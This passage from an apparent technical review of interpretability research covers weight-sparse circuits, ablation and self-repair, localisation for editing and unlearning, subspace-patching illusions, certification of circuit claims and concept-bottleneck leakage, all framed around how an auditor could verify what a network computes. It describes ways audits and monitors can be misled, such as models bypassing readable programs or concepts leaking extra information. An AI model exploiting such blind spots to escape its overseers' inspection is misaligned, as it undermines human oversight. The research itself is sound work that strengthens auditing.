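The circuit for closing lists gives better evidence of faithfulness, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict mistakes. A detector responds to every opening bracket. One attention head averages the detector's values over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the residual stream as a measure of nesting depth. Another head uses this measure as its query and, if it is large enough, adds a signal for two closing brackets.

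An average is a poor way to count brackets because it falls as the text gets longer. One bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, but two in 40 give only 0.05. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment beforehand. These tests used the whole model, not just the circuit, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

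This circuit is much harder to isolate. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the simplified description leaves out components with another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

### Why sparsity does not separate data from control

The first head writes the nesting depth as data, and the second head reads it to determine the selection. Sparse training allows the same number to serve both purposes because it limits how many connections a unit has but not what they carry. Carmantini and colleagues reserved some units in their network for data and others for control. In a weight-sparse transformer, by contrast, one component can copy a number while another uses the same number to direct attention. The quotation circuit likewise derives both its key and its value from the same two numbers.

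The weight-sparse network also has no component that selects which circuit runs. All the nonzero weights act on every input, so an auditor has nothing like a routing log to consult. Gao and colleagues suggest combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, which would add a router, but the router would still read the same vector as the experts.

### When a small circuit misrepresents the model

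Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on short stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked readable. But Drori found four ways in which the circuits differed from the models they came from.

The search could find a circuit even for a nonsense task. Drori asked for "when" after sentences about a girl and "is" after sentences about a boy, and a circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", was easier, taking about 10 nodes. But a search that succeeds on a nonsense task can produce mechanisms that the model never uses.

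In one pronoun circuit, the attention head gave every token equal weight, but in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only values that were near zero everywhere except at names. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full model.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In all the sentences used for the search, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On new sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81 per cent, but many of the circuits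 gave it almost none. These circuits used a rule that fitted the search sentences but differed from the one the model used.

Such circuits can arise because the search removes many nodes at once and can choose a combination whose removal happens to produce the right answer. In a reply to the post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition suggested testing circuits by restoring whichever discarded nodes do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar test. Another cause is *layer normalisation*, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size. When few nodes remain, it amplifies their values, which can turn a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. Preventing this made the circuits much larger, but improved their behaviour on the new sentences in only one of two models.

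Drori's criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have made Drori's circuits more faithful, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard, which replaces each value thought to be irrelevant with a value the same node takes on other text. The successful predictions about long lists support only the bracket circuit, one of their 20.

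Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then asked whether a dense model and one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero used the same circuit. The two models shared many of their ten highest-scoring attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance.

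Sheng and Fu also found some separation of function. The circuits for proofs that combined two rules included components that were absent from the circuits for either rule alone. Removing these components from a sparse model lowered its accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs, which is one half of a double dissociation.

### Can a single weight have a meaning?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from individual weights rather than from a task. They removed one weight at a time and showed a language model the passages where the sparse transformer's predictions changed most. The language model then wrote rules for when that weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

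Two checks test each rule. *Recovery* measures how much of the damage disappears if the weight is restored only where the rule applies. *Inverse* measures how much disappears if the weight is restored everywhere else. If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss and $L_{\text{cut}}$ is its loss without the weight,

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{cut}} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{elsewhere}} - L_0}{L_{\text{cut}} - L_0}$$

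Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.008, so inverse is 0.2. The weight meets both thresholds, since recovery must be at least 0.75 and inverse at most 0.25. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would give full recovery without explaining anything.

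Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the feedforward blocks of four models and tested the rules on text that the language model had not seen:

| Model | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test widens the gap between sparse and dense models, but even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights fail it. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights pass. Dense models are at a disadvantage in this test because few of their weights matter much individually. Weights that carry out an operation together could still be interpretable as a group, as parameter decomposition assumes.

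The rules can show distinctions that a description of a whole unit would miss. For example, one unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, but different incoming weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. However, the rules only describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

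### The cost of sparsity and bridges to dense models

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. The fastest parts of a graphics processor multiply solid blocks of numbers and cannot take advantage of scattered zeros. On an Nvidia H100, these parts perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's more flexible parts. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

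Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and readability. When the researchers widened a model without adding nonzero weights, it predicted text better and its circuits became smaller. But doubling the width quadruples the number of entries in a typical weight matrix, and their training method computes a gradient for every entry, including the zeros. The researchers also could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues listed scaling and the computation needed for training as unsolved problems.

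Gao and colleagues try to avoid replacing an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with small translators called *bridges* between the two before each attention and feedforward block. The training objective rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids that make the same predictions as the dense model. A hybrid runs one model up to some layer and the other from there on. The sparse model could then serve as a readable stand-in for the dense one.

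So far they have shown this in two small examples with a four-layer dense model. In the first, they changed the number for quotation type in the sparse model and translated that change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second, a similar change made it more likely to put a colon after "return True", as if the line began with "while", but this effect was weaker. Both effects were in the predicted direction, which suggests that the dense model represents the same information, though it may not process it in the same steps.

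### Looking for sparse circuits in trained models

Pruning, which deletes small weights from a trained model, takes much less computation than sparse training, but it does not seem to simplify the circuits. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned image models and compared the circuits for 100 classes. Setting 70 per cent of the weights to zero doubled the gap between the model's clustering and that of shuffled copies. Yet the average circuit used 15.0 per cent of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6 to 15.9 per cent in the main pruned models. The circuits contained far fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a computation around few connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that already depends on many.

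In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models with a penalty on attention links between positions. A 7-billion-parameter model kept 0.44 per cent of these links, while its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models and tasks tested, circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The penalty makes it easier to see where information moves, but the weight matrices that transform the information remain dense.

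*Sparse weight decomposition* rewrites those matrices. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each matrix $W$ as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

This puts a row of new units, each with few connections, between the inputs and the outputs. For example, if each of four outputs is the sum of the same four inputs, $W$ has 16 nonzero weights. One unit that adds up the inputs and passes the total to every output needs only eight weights.

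Yan and colleagues first replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They compared the result with *transcoders*, networks trained to imitate a feedforward block using sparse features, and with a variant of Bushnaq and colleagues' method. At nearly equal prediction error, sparse decomposition needed less than 1 per cent as much data and generally gave circuits with fewer units and connections.

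They then replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90, but adjusting the nonzero weights brought it down to 3.44. A model trained sparsely from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 on about 140 times as much text. The two models had similar circuits on two of four tasks. On the other tasks, removing the circuit hardly affected the model trained from scratch. However, about a third of that model's weights were nonzero, which makes it a poor proxy for the models of Gao and colleagues.

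The adjustment also rewarded good predictions of text rather than agreement with GPT-2's own calculations, so a circuit in the adjusted model may not describe the original. The new units do not always act independently either. In a feedforward block, many of them feed into the same non-linear function, so the effect of removing one can depend on which others are active.

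## What does finding an operation in one place show?

Researchers have traced operations to a few units, to a subspace or to a module trained for the purpose. A finding of this kind can support four different claims about the part:

1. It is *necessary*: the network cannot do the job without it.
2. It is *sufficient*: the network can still do the job when everything else is neutralised.
3. It is *selective*: other jobs do not depend on it.
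4. It *implements* the stated operation: it carries out the step that the investigator names, such as adding two numbers, and does not merely supply something that this step needs.

Evidence for one claim can be strong while another is false.

### Two units that can each do the job

Take a network with two inputs, $x$ and $z$, each of which is 0 or 1. It has to report both, and it has four units:

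$$u = 1, \qquad A = B = \max(0,\; x + u - 1), \qquad C = \max(0,\; z + u - 1)$$

The report of $x$ is $\min(1, A + B)$, and the report of $z$ is $C$. Setting units to zero gives these results:

| Units removed | Report of $x$ | Report of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | works | works |
| $B$ | works | works |
| $A$ and $B$ | fails | works |
| $C$ | works | fails |
| $u$ | fails | fails |

Removing $A$ changes nothing, because $B$ still reports $x$, and the same is true the other way round. Only removing both shows that the report of $x$ depends on them. An investigator who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. (In the gait network, an ablation also had no effect, but only because the missing output should have been zero anyway.)

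The unit $u$ has the same value whatever $x$ and $z$ are, but no other unit can rise above zero without it. If the investigator tests only the report of $x$, $u$ is the only unit whose removal changes it, so $u$ looks like the unit that detects $x$. Testing the report of $z$ as well would correct this mistake.

The method of removal matters too. Replacing $u$ with its average value would have no effect, because its average is 1. Setting everything except $A$ to zero makes the network fail, unless $u$ is also kept. Whether $A$ counts as sufficient therefore depends on whether the investigator treats $u$ as part of the mechanism or the background.

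### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried methods from neuroscience on a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

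Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games when removed. Some were necessary for only one game, so an investigator might speak of a "Donkey Kong transistor". If another transistor were necessary only for Space Invaders, the two would form a double dissociation.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, and none of them is specific to a game. A transistor that is necessary for only one of the three games tested may well be necessary for a fourth. These transistors are necessary for Donkey Kong and not for the other two games, but they do not implement anything that a player would recognise as Donkey Kong.

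The tasks were part of the problem, because each game uses many of the chip's operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step. Testing a neural network on "chemistry questions" or "trucks" has the same problem, because the network may have no operation specific to that task.

### When later layers compensate

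Language models often resemble the network with units $A$ and $B$. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's answer. The *total effect* is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

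For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, even though later layers also lose an input they may need. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

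McGrath and colleagues illustrate this *self-repair* with a small model. A part normally passes on its input $u$, so that $x = u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $u = 3$, the intact network outputs 3 + 0. If someone sets $x$ to zero, the network outputs 0 + 3. Unlike $B$, this backup contributes nothing until the first part fails, so recording the intact network's activity would not reveal it.

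Some apparent backup involves no second mechanism. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on general text. They found self-repair in many later heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes ablating a helpful head even improved the prediction. Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. If removing a head reduces this to $S'$, the score of the correct token changes by

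$$\Delta \text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 directly, and removing it shrinks the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been replaced, although no other part now does what the head did. The repair also depends on how one removes the head. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it mattered most, $S/S'$ was above 1 in 91 per cent of cases when the head's output was replaced with values from other text, and in all cases when it was replaced with zeros.

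Layers also counteract one another in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Some of what looks like repair after an ablation may therefore be the next layer omitting a correction it would normally make. The next layer may also partly cancel the result an operation writes.

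A large effect after ablation is still evidence that the ablated part is necessary, but McGrath and colleagues think a network may compensate best for the loss of important parts.

### Does a fact's location predict where to edit it?

If an operation or a fact is located in one place in a network, changing it there should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on facts.

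They located each fact with *causal tracing*. In one example, a model continued a sentence about the location of the Space Needle with "Seattle", with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowered the probability to 0.001. The method then restores the original values in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

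If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues made the edits with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in a feedforward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. ROME's designers had chosen the layer from average tracing results. Hase and colleagues instead compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could state correctly.

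In the layer that ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

The edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible change on average in every layer tested except the last, so there may have been little left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, each with four editing methods. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which is almost the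 situation that tracing creates.

To explain this, they hypothesize that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still consider tracing useful for learning where a model carries information as it runs. Tracing helped show that feedforward blocks in the early and middle layers matter for recalling facts, particularly at the last word of the subject's name. ROME also works better on average when it targets that word. But they conclude that a successful edit does not necessarily confirm a claim about where information is, because the best place to intervene may be elsewhere.

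### Edits at random places

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a case in which editing seemed to confirm where an operation was located. An earlier method made the model Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. It chose the heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to each head's output.

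Wang and Veitch first repeated this and compared the chosen heads with 16 random selections of 16 heads. The chosen heads worked far better, with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. However, the method used the same recorded activity to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors, so the result is weaker evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads than many researchers would have assumed. At a head whose activity hardly distinguished true from false answers, the vector would be mostly noise, so the edit would work poorly whether or not the head could affect truthfulness.

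They therefore looked for the best possible edit at each place. They trained a small change to the model, restricted to the selected heads, to make truthful answers more likely than untruthful ones. They also ran the same training without the restriction, as a benchmark for aligning the whole model. They scored the results for both truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying very little.

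At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as aligning the whole model. At random sets of 16 heads, it often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them each matched the whole-model result. None of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

A successful edit thus shows that someone can change the behaviour from a particular place, which is weaker than any of the four claims. Training can use a head to introduce a tendency that the head had no part in before. The experiment does not rule out a special role for the original heads. They kept a slight advantage when the model chose between fixed answers, and Wang and Veitch suggest, without treating it as established, that these heads might be connected with what the model "knows" rather than what it writes. They say that an auditor could monitor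 truthfulness by watching a few heads only if the location were unique or at least necessary.

### Unlearning facts from a known place

Causal tracing and probing can both pick the wrong place. *Unlearning*, which means removing knowledge from a trained model, is a cleaner test because researchers can first put the knowledge in a place they choose.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught facts about invented authors to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first taught each model the facts it should keep. They then taught it the facts it would have to forget, training only a random 10 per cent of the *value vectors*, which the units in a feedforward block write to the residual stream. Finally, they tried to remove these facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

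The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The score measures how well the model forgets one set of facts while keeping the other, over the whole course of unlearning, and higher is better:

| Unlearning method | In the place that holds the facts | In another place |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (WGA) | 0.593 | 0.586 |
| Preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.619 | 0.625 |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.492 | 0.497 |
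| Scrambled representations (RMU) | 0.502 | 0.506 |

Across both models, four methods and two measures, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). In a separate test where the place was not known, Lee and colleagues found that three existing localisation methods did slightly worse than choosing vectors at random. They conclude that there may be no single set of weights that unlearning has to change, but caution that the result may not carry over to normally trained models, which learn facts with all their weights.

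These scores describe the model directly after unlearning and do not show whether the facts can return. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also tested whether they can. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, using gradient routing to confine the details to be forgotten to a known set of weights scattered at random through most of the model. They measured precision as the chance that a weight from this set would score higher than a weight from outside it on a measure of how unlearning had changed each weight, so guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise of three existing methods reached only 0.515, although it suppressed the answers well.

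A method given the right weights to change reached 0.915. The researchers then trained each model on other people's details and repeatedly prompted it for the forgotten ones. The method given the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses. This suggests that changing the right weights is more likely to erase a fact than changing others, which may only hide it.

That is stronger evidence for localisation than the immediate scores reported by Lee and colleagues, but it is not decisive. The informed method also used a different unlearning algorithm from the others, so place was not the only difference. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method resisted the attack equally well. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) also reports a controlled experiment in which researchers could identify the storage place accurately, but this did not predict which intervention would work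 better.

It may matter more which step of recall the unlearning changes. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* for changing the blocks that look up a fact instead of those that later extract it for the answer. They reason that if the fact still reaches the residual stream, someone may find another way to extract it.

How much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the rest may also matter. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms tested, models with less entangled representations forgot the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the rest. This supports separating knowledge during training, as Roland and colleagues did with their virology module, more than it supports searching for it afterwards. Boglioni and colleagues also suggest confining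 sensitive knowledge to specific weights or modules from the start.

### Directions that wake a dormant pathway

An intervention can also create the mechanism it seems to find. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes one way this can happen in *subspace patching*, where an investigator replaces a network's activations along one direction with those from another input.

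Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for a female name and −1 for a male name, but it is *disconnected*, meaning that no later layer uses it. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0 but later layers would respond if it changed. The layer's state is (1, 0) for a female name and (−1, 0) for a male name, and in both cases it has no effect on the output.

Now take the diagonal direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states have the values $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along it. Giving the male name's state the female name's value along $v$ produces

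$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The dormant unit is now active, and the output changes. The network never uses this layer to carry gender, and replacing the whole state, (−1, 0) with (1, 0), would have no effect. Yet the changed output makes it look as though the investigator has found the direction that carries gender through the layer.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a language model that had to work out which of two people received something. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that replacing the entire output of the same feedforward block instead increased that preference by 8 per cent. Checking the size of the edit would not reveal the problem. In the example above, the edit has a length of about 1.4, which is less than the distance of 2 between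 the two natural states.

Wu and colleagues argued in a published reply that such effects can still be meaningful. A subspace may also have a larger effect than the whole layer for other reasons. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that even the direction Makelov and colleagues regarded as genuine had a larger effect than replacing everything at the same place. A larger effect from the subspace is therefore a useful warning sign, but it cannot alone show whether a mechanism is real. The problem is most serious when an investigator trains the direction to maximise its effect. Dissociation scores for learned subspaces, such as those of Saha and colleagues, need this kind of check as well as random maps.

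### What a finite number of experiments can settle

Even a well-designed intervention uses only a limited number of inputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves which claims about a mechanism such experiments can establish and how many trials this takes.

A *certificate*, in their sense, is a rule for asserting a claim that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the true mechanism is. Among all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, one is the hardest to distinguish from the true mechanism. The *information distance*, $D^*$, measures how much evidence each trial gives on average against that rival when the investigator divides the trials between the available experiments in the best way. The theorem has two parts:

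- If $D^* = 0$, no number of trials helps. Any certificate will assert the claim with probability at most $\alpha$, even though the claim is true.
- If $D^* > 0$, the claim can be certified. Any certificate that is sure to assert it eventually needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average, and a suitable experiment approaches this minimum as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

The distance can be zero because the measurements are taken in the wrong place. The researchers built a recurrent network and a simple chain of units whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

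For a claim about a circuit, the distance is easy to calculate. Suppose that swapping the outputs of certain attention heads for those from another prompt changes the model's answer accordingly with probability $\mu$, and the claim is that $\mu$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For a single candidate set of heads,

$$D^* = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1 - \mu)\ln\frac{1 - \mu}{1 - \tau}$$

With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a set that succeeds 95 per cent of the time needs at least about 180 trials, while one that succeeds 91 per cent of the time needs at least about 5,200. In audits of six versions of GPT-2, the actual number of trials was between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

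Estimating success on a batch of prompts, the usual practice, is much less reliable near the threshold. With 100 prompts and many candidate sets, this method accepted 38 per cent of claims that were false by half a percentage point. None of the 3,600 certificate audits of such claims accepted one.

He, Wu and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they registered the claim, the candidate heads and the expected number of trials. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a set of heads no larger than a given size was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions fell within the registered range in 89 per cent of cases, and the range was meant to cover 80 per cent.

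One example is enough to show that a small set of heads is sufficient, but showing that no smaller set would do requires ruling out every alternative. Testing each head in a model individually took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. Together, the two results give the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. Three models from one family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. The middle-sized model needed exactly two heads, and the smaller and larger ones needed exactly three.

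The guarantee covers only the quantity defined in the claim and the kind of prompts the researchers sampled. A certificate that two heads are sufficient to change the answer does not show what the heads compute. It also does not rule out a badly chosen intervention. A direction that activates a dormant pathway could still be certified, because its effect on the output is real and repeatable.

### Evidence for each of the four claims

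Each claim therefore needs its own intervention and its own comparison:

| Claim | What to do | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | remove the part in several ways, alone and together with possible backups | random parts of the same size |
| Sufficient | neutralise everything else and test on inputs not used to find the part | random parts of the same size, and the same search on a nonsense task |
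| Selective | remove the part and test many other jobs, including some that share steps with the first | parts that serve the other jobs |
| Implements the operation | replace the part with a program for the stated operation | programs for rival operations |

Random parts are a fair comparison only if they receive an equally good intervention, such as the trained edits in the truthfulness experiment. They should also match the chosen parts in size and level of activity, because silencing a highly active part may do damage whatever its function. If intervening on random parts works just as well, even a large effect is little evidence that the operation is located in the chosen place.

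To avoid choosing an explanation to fit the results, the investigator writes down the part, the inputs, the expected change and the result that would count as failure before running the test. For claims about necessity, sufficiency and selectivity, predicting the size of the damage is usually enough. For a claim about implementation, the investigator has to predict particular answers, including wrong ones, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket circuit.

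Replacing the part is a still more direct test. Jonas and Kording describe a standard by which someone understands a part once they can specify its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for an artificial component to replace it. In the four-unit network, a program that always outputs 1 can replace $u$ without changing the network's behaviour. A program that detects $x$ cannot, because the report of $z$ would then fail whenever $x$ is 0. The investigator has to remove $B$ before testing a program for $A$, because with $B$ in place even a program that always outputs 0 would seem to work.

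## Which questions of an audit does the separation answer?

Finding out what a single part does can take several experiments, and an audit has to cover the whole network. Separate parts should keep this manageable, because an auditor could examine each one and then combine the results. The work saved depends on how much the parts affect one another.

### Why separate parts should be easier to check

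Suppose a network has ten modules, and each can be in one of four conditions, such as receiving one of four kinds of input. The number of cases to test depends on how the modules interact:

| Interaction between modules | Cases to test |
|---|---|
| None | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| A chain, with each module passing only "yes" or "no" to the next | 4 + 9 × 8 = 76 |
| Any two modules can affect each other's results | 45 × 16 = 720 |
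| Every combination of conditions can matter | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 |

The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. One example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and poorly insulated partitions dividing each room into cubicles. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently at first, and later depends on the others only through their overall temperatures. Once temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. A narrow interface would serve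 the same purpose in a modular network.

Simon expected such systems to be common because they are easier to assemble. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches with 1,000 parts. One has to start again after every interruption, while the other builds stable groups of ten parts and loses only the current group. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption as each part is added, Simon estimated that the first watchmaker would take about 4,000 times as long as the second (an exact calculation gives about 2,000). But this argument gives little reason to expect modules in a trained network, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling finished parts.

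Small weights between modules do not guarantee that the modules hardly affect each other. The building can be a poor guide here because heat flow is linear, so a weak connection has a weak effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability. In the gait generator, for example, changing a value from 0.25 to 0.2499 selects a different operation.

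Seet and colleagues base their case for localised architectures on simpler models, such as one that adds up a separate function of each input:

$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

An inspector can read each input's contribution separately. But many problems also need terms for combinations of inputs, and ten inputs allow 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Seet and colleagues imagine a model that is penalised for each such term, so that it combines inputs only when this improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. They partly blame current hardware for the lack of such models. Graphics processors exchange data so quickly that dense connections are practical, whereas hardware with slower links and more capable nodes would force designers to keep computations local.

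The paper reports no experiments, and its main evidence comes from small tables of data, on which decision trees often beat neural networks. Its example of a working localised architecture is the brain, but it says that the brain is hard to interpret. It attributes this mainly to the unfamiliar functions that nerve cells compute. An auditor would therefore need readable operations as well as local ones.

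### Which operations exist, and when does each run?

Separating a network into modules gives an auditor a list of parts to inspect, and a gate or router adds a record of which parts ran. Neither shows what operation each part performs, because one module can take over another's function and an expert can have several unrelated functions.

A module can also contain the right operation without the network depending on it. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced attention heads in a transformer of about 8,000 parameters with short, readable programs, then trained the model further to restore its performance. It recovered, but the model had learned to bypass the programs. When Somani changed the training so that the replaced heads mattered individually, the mechanism moved partly into a later head. Someone who read only the programs would therefore have misunderstood how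 the model worked, even if they had described the programs correctly.

For a larger model, Somani froze every weight outside the programs and trained only weights whose contribution disappears when the programs are removed. This prevents training from creating a new bypass but doesn't remove an existing one, so the auditor still has to test for that.

### What does each operation read and write?

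An interface should be easiest to audit when each of its values has a name. In a *concept bottleneck model*, one part of the network predicts human-chosen concepts, such as "black wings", and a second part uses these predictions to give the final answer, such as a bird's species. The predictions appear to be a complete record of the information available to the second part.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's concept values can carry much more information than the concepts they are named after. The model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Those correct values alone should have given 50 per cent accuracy, but the model reached 69 per cent.

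The extra information came from the probabilities. If the first part gives a 9 a 3 per cent chance of being a 4 and gives a 0 a chance of 0.01 per cent, both round to "no", but the second part can tell them apart. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the answer $y$ that the probabilities $\hat{c}$ add to the yes-or-no values $c$:

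$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

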